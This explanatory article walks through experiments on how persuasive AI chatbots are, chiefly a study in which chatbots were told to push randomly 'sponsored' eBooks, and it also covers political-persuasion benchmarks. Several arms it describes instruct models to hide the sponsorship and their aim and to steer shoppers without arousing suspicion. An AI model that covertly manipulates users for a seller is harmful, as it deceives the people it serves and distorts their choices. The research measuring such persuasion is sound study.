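# Measuring how persuasive chatbots are: experiments on choice, purchase and noticing bias

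## How does an experiment on chatbot persuasion work?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. A company that deploys a chatbot for shopping writes standing instructions for it, called a system prompt, which customers normally don't see. The company can also connect the model to a product database, so that one program both finds the products and describes them.

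A chatbot gives a seller a way to influence customers through the advice they asked for. Steering here means any attempt by a system to move a person towards an option chosen by someone else. Shops and search sites have long steered people, mostly by selling the best positions on the page. A shopper can learn to scroll past a paid result, but in a conversation the recommendation and the promotion can be in the same sentence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) describe the commercial pressure behind this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Language models are expensive to run, large companies have started testing advertisements in them, and the consultancy Bain estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. Their experiment, run at Princeton University with 2,012 participants, is the most complete example of the method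 so far.

### From opinions to choices

Most earlier research on persuasion by language models dealt with opinions. The researcher asks people what they think about an issue, lets them talk to a chatbot or read a text, and asks again. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, for example, 770 participants held 3,080 conversations with one of four models about subjects such as climate change and misinformation on social media. After each round, they reported how convinced they still were of their original position.

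Participants lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating, so they can move a point along the scale out of politeness or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find (a demand effect). It is also hard to know what a small shift on a scale means in practice. A choice between products is easier to interpret because participants expect to receive the product they choose and not the others. They can still be swayed by what they think the researchers want, but those who care which product they get would then have to give up the one they prefer.

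Salvi and colleagues note that the few existing experiments on consumers used simple either-or choices or constrained laboratory settings, so they wanted a large catalogue and a decision with something at stake. Researchers can also record behaviours other than choice, and some have measured spending. An account in ProMarket, a publication on competition and markets, describes an experiment on how much people spend when they shop with a chatbot's advice.

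### Random assignment and the comparator

Researchers need experiments because browsing records can't show what the same person would have looked at without the assistant, or with a differently instructed one. These records are still useful evidence of how people behave in real shops. *Straight to the Product* (Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the previous week, visits to the product that the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. But a person who asks about a particular vacuum cleaner may already have been close to buying it.

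Researchers randomly assign each participant to a treatment, and the resulting groups are called arms. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in their pre-existing traits, including ones nobody measured, such as a taste for thrillers or a distrust of computers. If participants' choices then differ between arms by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

An experiment measures a chatbot's effect relative to a comparator, which might be a search engine, a neutral chatbot, a human adviser or no advice at all. Suppose that 50% of people pick a certain product after talking to a chatbot instructed to push it, 40% after talking to a neutral chatbot, and 20% after using a search engine. The effect of the pushy chatbot is then 30 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages) relative to search and 10 pp relative to the neutral chatbot. Both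 figures are correct, but only the 10 pp isolates the effect of the instructions, because the comparison with search also includes any effect of the conversation itself. Much confusion about how persuasive chatbots are comes from people quoting figures with different comparators.

### One participant's path

The Princeton paper appeared as a preprint in April 2026, and there seems to be no journal version yet. That month Salvi's website listed it without a journal, next to an earlier study of GPT-4 published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On 29 October, 山下's (2026) column on the Japanese news site ITmedia, *AIチャットが勧める広告商品、選択率が約3倍に こっそり他商品けなし誘導 米研究者らが検証*, still cited the preprint.

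This section follows one participant through the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. She comes from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers admitted only members who live in the United States, have English as their first language, and have agreed to join studies that involve deception. She starts with a 45-second survey about what she uses her devices for, such as streaming, games or podcasts. To continue, she must read eBooks on at least one or two days in a typical week. The other questions are there to hide this requirement, though one also excludes anyone who claims to regularly use their devices for crossing the Atlantic Ocean. The researchers turned away 3,726 people, about 65% of those who answered, for reading eBooks too rarely.

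Because of the filter, participants are choosing something they might actually want, but the results describe frequent eBook readers rather than shoppers in general. In the final sample, 62% were women, and about three quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week.

She then answers questions about her age, education, reading habits and trust in AI, with a second attention check hidden in a long paragraph. She may not use her own AI tools or look the books up on the web. If someone fails an attention check, the researchers drop that person and recruit a replacement.

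The participant then shops from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers took these from two lists on the book site Goodreads, where readers vote for the best books of the 2010s and the 2020s. They kept only titles with complete records and a price between $2.99 and $10, and the average price is $7.40. Each book had been liked by a fair number of readers, so a participant whom the system steers does not end up with a bad book.

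If she is in one of the chatbot arms and asks for a novel about the Second World War, the model sends a search query to the catalogue. The retrieval software has already converted each book's title, authors, genres and description into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the query in the same way and returns the five books whose lists are closest to the query's. The system then picks one of the five at random as the sponsored product. "Sponsored" here means only that the system favours the book; no publisher is paying.

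That draw is a second randomisation, in addition to the assignment of people to arms. Because the sponsored book is drawn at random, it matches her request as well, on average, as the other four. If the promotion had no effect, she would still choose a sponsored book about one time in five. In a real shop, the products with an advertising budget may also be the more popular ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the advertisement from the appeal of the product.

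She can refine her request and see five more books, again with one sponsored. The software never shows her the same book twice, so a book cannot be sponsored in one set of results and unsponsored in another. The session ends when she clicks on the book she wants. She expects to receive the eBook within a month, in addition to $2 for taking part.

The participant then completes a survey about her experience, her confidence in the choice and how likely she is to read the book soon. It also asks whether she noticed any bias in the recommendations. If she answers yes, she sees all the books from her session and marks the ones that the system seemed to favour. She is then offered a choice between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash. In the paper's overview of the design, the survey comes before this offer, so she has already had to think about bias by the time she decides. The researchers then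 explain the true purpose of the study and reveal which books were sponsored. After this debriefing, she chooses between the book and the dollar again, and this final choice determines her bonus. The median participant took about 11 minutes to complete the study.

The researchers could not deliver the eBooks for logistical reasons, so they paid each participant the retail price of their book instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting all the data, so every participant chose believing they would receive the book.

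### The five arms

What she sees while shopping depends on her arm. The sponsored books come first in all five.

| Arm | People | Dates (2026) | Interface | Descriptions of the books | What participants learn about sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement | 402 | 19–26 January | Search bar, ten results a page, two of them sponsored | Original catalogue text | Nothing until the debriefing |
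| Chat–Placement | 403 | 19–26 January | Chatbot with a swipeable row of five books, one sponsored | Original catalogue text | Nothing until the debriefing |
| Chat–Persuasion | 404 | 19–26 January | As in Chat–Placement | The chatbot writes them and pushes the sponsored book hard | Nothing until the debriefing |
| Chat–Persuasion Explicit | 400 | 9–11 February | As in Chat–Placement | The chatbot writes them and pushes the sponsored book hard | A warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the book |
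| Chat–Persuasion Subtle | 403 | 9–11 February | As in Chat–Placement | The chatbot writes them and pushes the sponsored book without arousing suspicion | Nothing until the debriefing |

The two placement arms resemble ordinary paid placement, where an advertiser pays only for position. In Chat–Placement, the researchers told the model to ignore which book was sponsored. In the three persuasion arms, they told it to make the sponsored book sound much more attractive than the rest and let it choose the technique.

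Only the Explicit arm is open about the promotion. The instructions for both Chat–Persuasion and Chat–Persuasion Subtle forbade the model to reveal the sponsorship or its own aim, and said that participants had consented to deception. The Subtle version added that people should not be able to notice the steering and called for, among other things, descriptions of similar length for all the books.

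The experiment also randomly assigned each participant in a chat arm to one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b. Roughly 80 people talked to each model in each arm. If the experiment had used only one model, a striking result might have been specific to that company's product.

Neighbouring arms mostly differ in one respect, so they are useful to compare. Search–Placement and Chat–Placement differ mainly in the interface. Chat–Persuasion differs from Chat–Placement by adding the instruction to persuade, but it also replaces the catalogue text with text written by the model. No arm has the model write its own descriptions without favouring any book. I would not expect even-handed descriptions to help a randomly chosen book much, but the design cannot rule it out.

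The first three arms in the table formed one study, run in January, and the last two formed another, run about two weeks later in February. Participants were randomly assigned to arms within each study, but not to one study or the other. Comparing the labelled chatbot with the unlabelled one therefore assumes that Prolific supplied much the same kind of people both times. That is a mild assumption, since the website and screening were the same and the gap was short, but it makes the comparison less reliable than one based on random assignment.

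### What the researchers count

The persuasion rate is the share of participants who select a sponsored product. The sales rate is the share who keep the chosen book when offered $1 instead. Bias detection accuracy is the share of sponsored books among those a participant names as favoured, and anyone who reports no bias scores zero. The three measures can differ because a participant may pick a sponsored book, then take the dollar instead, and not notice the bias.

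### How sure can anyone be of a percentage?

Suppose 20% of the 400 people in an arm pick a sponsored book. Another 400 people from the same population would give a slightly different figure by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* among *n* people it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 16% to 24%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

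The difference between two arms is less certain than either share, because both shares vary by chance. With two arms like this one, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 pp. The difference has to exceed roughly 5.5 pp for its interval to exclude zero, and researchers then call it statistically significant. They often also report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. The usual threshold for significance is 5%.

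Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per arm to detect differences of about 10 percentage points in the persuasion rate. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect of 3 or 4 points, so a non-significant result doesn't rule out a difference that small. Their published percentages come from a regression that weights the five models equally within each arm, but because the groups are so similar in size, the results are almost identical to the raw shares.

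Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and each could produce a false alarm by chance. If the ten tests were independent and each used the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They are not independent, since every arm takes part in four of them, so the researchers used a method that allows for the overlap. They simulated 500,000 sets of results, assuming no true difference between any of the arms, and recorded the largest gap in each set, measured in standard errors. An observed gap counts as significant only if it exceeds the largest gap in 95% of the simulated sets. This widens the interval from 1.96 standard errors on each side to about 2.7, and raises the 5.5 pp hurdle in the example above to nearly 8 pp. The researchers applied the correction to each outcome separately. For exploratory questions, such as whether the five models differ,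 they used a looser correction that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the findings they call significant.

No correction helps if researchers try twenty analyses and report the best one. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated document with their hypotheses, sample size, outcomes and planned tests before they collect data. In the registry entry for *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) commit to recruiting 200 people on Prolific. Each person makes 20 choices between pairs of simple lotteries, and one lottery in each pair is strictly better than the other. Marketing techniques promote the worse lottery in half of the pairs. The researchers also name their main outcome (whether the person picks the worse lottery) and their main test (whether marketing raises such choices more among people than among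 AI models given the same pairs).

Salvi and colleagues preregistered both their studies. They replaced two of the planned statistical tests with tests that express effects in percentage points, and report that the original tests lead to the same conclusions. Their supplement lists every registered prediction next to its result, including those that failed.

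## What does a persuasion rate count?

In January 2026, 247 of the 404 people in the Chat–Persuasion arm chose a sponsored book, compared with 90 of 402 in Search–Placement. Salvi and colleagues report these results as persuasion rates of 61.2% and 22.4%. They define a persuasion rate as the share of people who select a sponsored product, whatever their reason. Since 2007, economists have used the term for the share a message persuaded among the people it reached who were not already convinced. By that definition, the same two results give a single rate of 50%. Studies of political opinion also report effects in "scale points" and "shift values", which measure different things even when the numbers look similar.

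### Why the chance level is exactly 20%

A share of 61.2% is hard to interpret unless we know what it would have been without the promotion. Most shops don't know that figure, but the researchers knew it before anyone took part because they chose the sponsored books at random. The random draw sets it at one in five in the search arm and the chatbot arms.

Salvi and colleagues explain the 20% by imagining participants who choose at random among the displayed products. The figure would hold even if participants had strong preferences, as long as the draw of sponsored products didn't depend on them. If all 404 people in Chat–Persuasion had wanted the same novel, the software would still have sponsored it for only about 81 of them.

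"Promotion" includes position here, because the sponsored books come first in every arm. If people tend to choose the first book they see, the share rises above 20%, and this counts as an effect of promotion even if nobody has argued for the book. In Search–Placement, the effect of position was small at most. People would make about 80 sponsored choices by chance, and the researchers counted 90. A gap of that size or larger would occur about 24% of the time if promotion had no effect. In Chat–Persuasion, the researchers counted 247 sponsored choices, about 20 standard errors above the 81 or so expected by chance.

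Sponsored books are drawn at random, so good and bad books have the same chance of promotion, and the researchers don't need a separate group to find out how many people would have chosen the promoted book anyway. They would need one if the chatbot always promoted the same bestseller. One arm could still draw more attractive sponsored books by chance, but the standard error allows for that.

### One pair of results, seven numbers

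The table below shows the common measures for the two headline results. *yT* is the share choosing a sponsored product in the treatment arm (61.2%) and *yC* is the share in the comparator (22.4%). The intervals are 95% intervals for a single comparison.

| Measure | Formula | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the target | *yT* | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9% |
| Excess over chance | *yT* − 20% | 41.2 pp | 36.4 to 45.9 pp |
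| Difference from the comparator | *yT* − *yC* | 38.8 pp | 32.5 to 45.1 pp |
| Ratio | *yT* / *yC* | 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Odds ratio | [*yT* / (1 − *yT*)] / [*yC* / (1 − *yC*)] | 5.5 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Economists' rate, when the message reaches the whole treatment arm and nobody in the comparator | (*yT* − *yC*) / (1 − *yC*) | 50% | 43 to 56% |
| Share of sponsored choices due to the treatment | (*yT* − *yC*) / *yT* | 63% | 55 to 70% |

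The excess over chance compares the chatbot with no promotion at all. The difference of 38.8 pp is slightly smaller because it compares the chatbot with a search engine that also puts sponsored books first. Both figures can be read as the number of extra people per 100 who select a sponsored book. For every 100 people who shop with the persuasive chatbot instead of the search engine, about 39 more do so. A seller would probably want this second figure, whose interval widens to between 30.1 and 47.5 pp after correction for ten comparisons.

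The claim that the chatbot "nearly triples" sponsored choices is based on the ratio. The ratio is less precise than it sounds because its denominator is small and uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a little over double to more than triple. Its maximum also depends on the comparator. If 22.4% of people choose sponsored options to begin with, the ratio can't exceed about 4.5, even if everyone chooses them with the chatbot.

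Odds are the number of people who choose a sponsored book divided by the number who don't. Salvi and colleagues originally registered logistic regression as their method, which produces odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5.5 here means that people were 2.7 times as likely to choose a sponsored book, not 5.5 times as likely. The difference between the two figures grows as the shares of people choosing sponsored books grow.

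The last row shows what share of the people who chose a sponsored book in Chat–Persuasion would not have chosen one with the search engine. This share is 63%, assuming the chatbot deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book. The figure would suit a regulator who wants to know what share of a shop's sponsored sales resulted from the chatbot's persuasion.

### The economists' rate

Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate in 2007, in a study of whether the arrival of Fox News on local cable changed how people voted. The rate is based on the idea that a message can persuade only people who receive it and weren't already going to do what it promotes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) used the rate in *Persuasion* to compare studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors.

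Let *y0* be the share of people who would act without the message, *e* the share who receive it, and *f* the persuasion rate. The share who act in any group is then

*y* = *y0* + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y0*).

Writing this once for the treatment group and once for the control group, and subtracting, gives *yT* − *yC* = (*eT* − *eC*) × *f* × (1 − *y0*). Rearranged, that is the published formula:

*f* = (*yT* − *yC*) / (*eT* − *eC*) × 1 / (1 − *y0*).

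DellaVigna and Gentzkow illustrate the persuasion rate with letters that urge people to vote. The letters raise turnout by 1 percentage point, but they reach only 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

The book experiment gives the same 50% from a very different starting point. Everyone in Chat–Persuasion talks to a model instructed to persuade and nobody in Search–Placement does, so *eT* − *eC* is 1 and the rate is 38.8 / 77.6. The two campaigns have the same persuasion rate, although one changes what 1 person in 100 does and the other changes what 39 in 100 do. The rate measures how well a message works on the people it can still win over, not how many of them there are.

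The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one of the studies that DellaVigna and Gentzkow summarise, a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12. The share who bought something rose from 33.9% to 36.7% among infrequent customers and from 66.8% to 69.1% among frequent customers. The infrequent customers show the larger increase, both in percentage points (2.8 against 2.3) and as a ratio. But the frequent customers have the higher persuasion rate (6.9% against 4.2%), because a smaller share of them would have bought nothing without the extra catalogues.

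In the book experiment, the 22.4% of the search arm counted as "already convinced" had no prior loyalty to sponsored products. Most of them probably just liked a book that had been randomly chosen to be sponsored. The 50% persuasion rate therefore means that about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book using the search engine would choose a sponsored one after talking to the persuasive chatbot.

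### What the economists' rate assumes

DellaVigna and Gentzkow state in a footnote that they assume exposure to the message is random and the persuasion rate is the same in both groups. Researchers rarely observe *y0*, so they use the control group's share *yC* instead. This works if hardly anyone in the control group receives the message or if its effect is small.

Outside experiments, exposure often makes persuasion hard to measure, since people who choose to watch a partisan channel may already lean its way. Jun and Lee, in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), show that the usual formula often overstates the true rate. They calculated the lowest rates compatible with the data from the voter turnout studies in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey. The published rates were higher, so the real effects may be smaller than reported. The book experiment avoids this self-selection because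 the researchers decided who talked to which chatbot.

The persuasion rate gives the exact share of people won over only if the message drives nobody away, and a hard sell may well drive some away. Out of 1,000 people, 224 would choose a sponsored book with the search engine and 612 would with the persuasive chatbot. If the chatbot puts nobody off, the 612 include all of the original 224, and the chatbot has won over 388 of the other 776, which is the 50%. At the other extreme, the sales talk annoys all 224 into choosing something else, and the 612 all come from the 776. The chatbot has then won over 79% of them.

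Each participant shops in only one arm, so the shares alone can't show which story is closer to the truth. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) derives the same kind of bounds for settings where a cutoff decides who gets a message. It treats the lower bound as the safe figure, and that bound equals the true rate if nobody reacts against the message. The book experiment's result is therefore better read as "at least half" than as "half", apart from sampling error.

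The highest persuasion rate among the two dozen results in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey is 29.7%, for a door-to-door campaign that raised money for a university centre. Those fundraisers had to get people to give money, whereas the chatbot in the book experiment only had to influence which of several suitable books people took for free, and everyone was going to choose something. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show that chatbots are far more persuasive than anything before them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message, what people believed beforehand and the persuader's incentives.

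### Two options or five

If an experiment offers two equally attractive products, people choose each one 50% of the time without any promotion. A result of 60% is then only 10 percentage points above chance, while in the book experiment it would be 40 points above. The headline shares from the two designs therefore can't sensibly be compared.

Subtracting the chance level doesn't fully solve this. Consider a sales pitch that wins over exactly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else:

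| Number of options | Share without promotion | Share with promotion | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 pp | 1.5 |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 40 pp | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 45 pp | 5.5 |

The pitch is equally effective in every row, but the difference nearly doubles and the ratio more than triples. With two options the ratio can't exceed 2, so no chatbot could "triple" sales in such an experiment. The economists' rate is 50% throughout because it corrects for the arithmetic effect of the number of options. It doesn't correct for the effect on how people choose. They may compare two products more carefully than ten, or care less which of ten similar ones they get.

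The baseline for a choice between two products isn't always 50% either. Bursztyn and colleagues plan to use lotteries in which one option is strictly better than the other, so attentive people should hardly ever pick the worse one, and the baseline for picking it is close to zero.

Researchers who use two fixed products, A and B, can measure the effect of steering without knowing what share of people would have chosen A anyway. They steer some people towards A and others towards B. The swing is A's share in the first group minus its share in the second. If A's share without steering is *a*, steering towards A raises it by *u*, and steering towards B lowers it by *v*, then *a* cancels and the swing is (*a* + *u*) − (*a* − *v*) = *u* + *v*.

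The swing adds together the sizes of two opposite effects, though, so it is larger than the effect relative to neutral advice. If both effects are equally strong, it is twice as large. Werner and colleagues' 36% swing would then correspond to 18 pp in each direction, and Greubel and colleagues' 52.9 pp swing to about 26 pp.

We can calculate a comparable figure for the book experiment. When a participant in Chat–Persuasion sees only one row of five books, she has a 61.2% chance of choosing the sponsored book. The other four share the remaining 38.8%, or 9.7% each. Sponsorship therefore raises a typical book's chance from 9.7% to 61.2%, a swing of 51.5 pp. This equals the economists' rate with pure chance as the starting point (41.2 / 80), as it always does when researchers draw the target at random from the same number of options. The swing is therefore a much better guide than the raw share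 for comparing experiments with different numbers of options.

### When the outcome is an opinion

Attitude studies have no chance level, because nobody knows in advance where people will place themselves on a scale. Researchers instead compare participants' answers with those of a control group, or with the participants' own earlier answers. They either average the change in attitude or count how many people crossed a chosen threshold, and the two methods can give quite different impressions.

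*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, run in August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees. Others watched a 43-second video of a human advocate or an unrelated placebo video. Everyone then rated the policy on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

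Chen and colleagues report effects of 0.203 "scale points" for the models and 0.135 for the human video, relative to the placebo. Before the analysis, they recoded the five-point answers as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference, so these effects are differences in the share of supporters. The models raised that share by 20.3 percentage points over the placebo group, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the original five-point scale, the effects were 0.569 and 0.415.

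The models' lead over the video also differs between the two versions, at about 50% on the yes-or-no measure and 37% on the full scale. On either measure, the comparison reflects more than the difference between AI and humans, because the chatbots presented much more material than a 43-second video can hold. The median conversation had seven turns, and the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words.

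A yes-or-no measure counts only people who cross its dividing line. It includes someone who goes from indifferent to mildly supportive but misses someone who goes from strongly to mildly opposed. The result therefore depends on how many people started near the line. The same experiment had chatbots argue against raising the federal minimum wage to $15. Their average effect on the five-point scale was nearly as large as for college fees (0.519 compared with 0.569), but on the yes-or-no measure it was only 13.6 pp, compared with 20.3 pp. This is probably because most participants strongly favoured a higher minimum wage at the start, so many could move quite far without ending up opposed.

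The order of two models on the minimum wage depended on the measure. Grok 4 was ahead of GPT-4.1 on the yes-or-no measure (12.7 against 11.7 pp) but behind it on the full scale (0.460 against 0.518). Both gaps could be due to chance, so either ranking is weak evidence about which model is more persuasive.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view. The effects ranged from 11.8 pp for Grok 4 to 18.7 pp for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures should be close to the economists' rate, because almost nobody was already convinced at the start. The figures from the first experiment are not close to it, because many of its participants already agreed with the chatbot.

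### Shift values and success rates

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses both kinds of measure. It covers 8,913 people who each discussed three topics, such as nuclear energy or self-driving cars, with a language model. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The model posed as a helpful assistant while trying to persuade them to take the opposite side.

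The shift value is how far a person's score moved in the direction the model argued for. For people who started at 5 or below, it is the final score minus the initial one, and for people who started at 6 or above, it is the initial score minus the final one. Someone who goes from 3 to 7 has a shift value of 4, and someone who goes from 9 to 10 has a shift value of −1. The successful persuasion rate is the share of dialogues with a shift value above zero. It ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72b to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

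The standard for success behind the 63.1% is far lower than the one behind the similar 61.2% in the book experiment. A person who drops from 10 to 9 counts as a success but still agrees almost completely with what they believed before. The report also describes no control group, so readers can't distinguish persuasion from ordinary variation in people's answers. If someone starts at 10, their answer can only vary downward, which is the direction that counts as success.

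The share of people who moved the wrong way gives some idea of the noise, although some of them may have reacted against the argument. It was about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 28% for Qwen. Subtracting this share from the success rate leaves a net 48% for Claude and 13% for Qwen, so Qwen, the weakest model, was probably much less persuasive than its success rate suggests.

The average shifts, from 1.83 to 2.36 points, can't be averages over all the dialogues. In 58.9% of Qwen's dialogues, the shift was zero or less. For Qwen's overall average to reach 1.83, the others would have to average at least 4.5 points. The standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) would then be at least 2.2, but the published value is 1.42. Perhaps the averages include only the dialogues in which people moved as intended. If so, Qwen's average over everyone is less than half a point.

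An updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports success rates of 82.2 to 98.8% for newer models, confusingly under the same names and in the same kind of table. But in these new tests another language model plays the person being persuaded, so the figures don't directly measure how well the models persuade people.

An average doesn't show how many people changed their views or how far each person moved. An average movement of one point on a ten-point scale could mean that everyone moved by one point, that a fifth of people moved by five and the rest stayed put, or that many people moved in opposite directions and their movements mostly cancelled out. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), people discussed policy proposals with language models that had no instructions to persuade. On US political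 issues, 44.0% said the conversation had changed their views, but answers moved by an average of only 0.94 points, in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 10. On AI policy, 43.8% reported a change, but the average movement was 1.30 points. A reader who saw only the percentages would think the two sets of conversations had been equally influential.

A participant either selects a sponsored book or doesn't, so the persuasion rate counts someone who couldn't decide between two novels and let the chatbot settle it the same as someone who gave up a clear favourite. The five books in each row all match the same request, so near-ties are probably common, and a small push may often be enough. The 61.2% is the share of final choices that were sponsored books, and it doesn't measure how strong a preference the chatbot had to overcome.

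## What does the comparison with a search engine show?

The 38.8-percentage-point difference between Search–Placement and Chat–Persuasion reflects everything that differed between the two arms: the interface, the number of books on a screen, the source of the descriptions, and the instruction to persuade.

A shop deciding whether to replace its search page with a sales chatbot can use the total effect as it stands, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the problem is chatbots themselves or the instructions companies give them.

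### Splitting the gap

The Chat–Placement arm sits between the two. Its participants talked to a chatbot, but they saw the original catalogue text and the model had no instruction to persuade. Of these 403 people, 108 chose a sponsored book, or 26.8% (95% interval 22.5 to 31.2%). The gap then splits like this:

61.2 − 22.4 = (26.8 − 22.4) + (61.2 − 26.8)

38.8 pp = 4.4 pp + 34.4 pp

Replacing the search page with a chatbot accounts for 4.4 percentage points (pp). The instruction to persuade, together with the new descriptions, accounts for 34.4 pp, or 89% of the total. After correction for ten comparisons, the interval for the 34.4 pp runs from 25.4 to 43.3 pp, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The interval for the 4.4 pp runs from −3.9 to 12.7 pp, and the adjusted p-value is 0.59.

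Salvi and colleagues conclude that a conversational interface by itself "offers little additional leverage". That is the best guess, but the data don't establish it, because the interval includes an interface effect of 10 percentage points, which would matter to a shop. They also describe the persuasion gap as an order of magnitude larger than the interface gap. The point estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but the factor would be about two if the interface effect were really 12.7 percentage points and the total stayed the same.

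The results don't show that putting a book first has a different effect in a chat than on a search page. The difference between Chat–Placement and Search–Placement is 4.4 pp, with a standard error of 3.0 pp, which is not statistically significant. Chat–Placement is significantly above the 20% chance level and Search–Placement is not, but those tests compare each arm only with chance.

The researchers had registered a weaker prediction, that the chatbot would produce at least as many sponsored choices as search, and a stronger one, that it would produce more. They count the weaker one as supported because the estimate is positive, but a claim of "at least as many" normally needs a margin fixed in advance. With the corrected interval, the result passes if the margin is 5 percentage points but fails if it is 3.

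Participants rated their overall experience higher with the chatbot (4.16 out of 5 in Chat–Placement) than with the search engine (3.85 in Search–Placement), a statistically significant difference. But using the chatbot didn't detectably change how often they chose a sponsored book.

### What is still mixed together

Even the 4.4 pp can't be attributed to conversation alone, because the two systems also searched differently. The search engine used the participant's own words as the query and returned 50 books over five pages. The chatbot could rephrase or expand the request before searching, and received five books per search.

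The length of the list also affects how well the promoted books match the search. On the first search page, the software picks two sponsored books at random from the ten closest matches and moves them to the top, so a shopper may see the ninth- and sixth-best matches before the best one. In the chat, the sponsored book is one of the five closest matches. The chance level is 20% either way, but on the search page the top position has to make up for a poorer match. A search page with five results might have closed the 4.4 pp gap without any conversation.

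The 34.4 pp difference reflects both the instruction to persuade and a change in who wrote the descriptions. In Chat–Persuasion, the model described all five books, and its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others. Even fair descriptions by the model could have changed how people read the row of books. Five long descriptions might lead some people to stop after the first book, which is always the sponsored one. Or descriptions tailored to the request might help people find the book that suits them best, making them less likely to choose the first book because of its position. The effect of the instruction alone could therefore be somewhat smaller or larger than 34.4 pp.

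The sponsored book comes first in every arm, so the experiment also can't show how well the model would sell a book placed third or fifth.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being put in a condition, but that identifying the effect of the conversation that follows requires further assumptions. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot will have very different conversations, partly because of traits that also affect their answers afterwards. In the bookshop, the same instructions produce different sales talk for someone who asks for a gift for an aunt and someone who wants "anything with dragons". The 34.4 pp is the average effect of giving the model those instructions, whatever it then wrote.

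### The arms that would separate them

The obvious remedy is a factorial design, in which researchers vary each factor separately and test every combination. Two interfaces and three kinds of description make six combinations, and the book experiment tested three of them.

| Interface | Original catalogue text | Model writes, favouring no book | Model writes, pushing the sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
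| Search results | 22.4% | No arm | No arm |
| Chatbot | 26.8% | No arm | 61.2% |

All six arms should show the same number of books per screen, with the same share sponsored. Comparing the columns within a row would separate the effect of changing the writer from the effect of the instruction to persuade. Randomising the sponsored book's position as well would double the number of arms to twelve and show how much the effect of the sales talk depends on the sponsored book being listed first.

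The most informative missing arm would put persuasive text on a search page. It would be easy to build, because the system prompt for Chat–Persuasion instructs the chatbot to nudge users through the book descriptions. A search page could display the same kind of text, newly generated for each query.

Its result would also show whether the split above depends on the order of the two changes. The split adds the interface first and the persuasion second, but one could also add persuasive text to the search page first and then replace the page with a chatbot. Both orders give the same split only if persuasive text is equally effective in both interfaces, in which case the missing arm would come out at 22.4 + 34.4 = 56.8%. If it came out at 35% instead, persuasive text would add only 12.6 pp to a search page, and the chatbot would add another 26.2 pp. The interface would then have a large effect,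 but only when the model is trying to sell something. The existing data are consistent with both possibilities.

Researchers call this kind of dependence an interaction, and measuring it takes many participants. The estimate is a difference between two differences, so chance variation in all four arms adds to its error. With 400 people in each arm and shares near 50%, its standard error is 5 pp, compared with about 3.5 pp for a simple difference between two arms. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 pp, researchers would need nearly 800 people per arm, about twice as many as the book experiment had.

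In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults either discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them or read a fixed message that the model had written. The conversations averaged seven turns. On a percentage scale of agreement, conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than its static message did, which made them 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. The static messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. If book descriptions work similarly, persuasive text on a search page would have much of the effect of a chatbot conversation.

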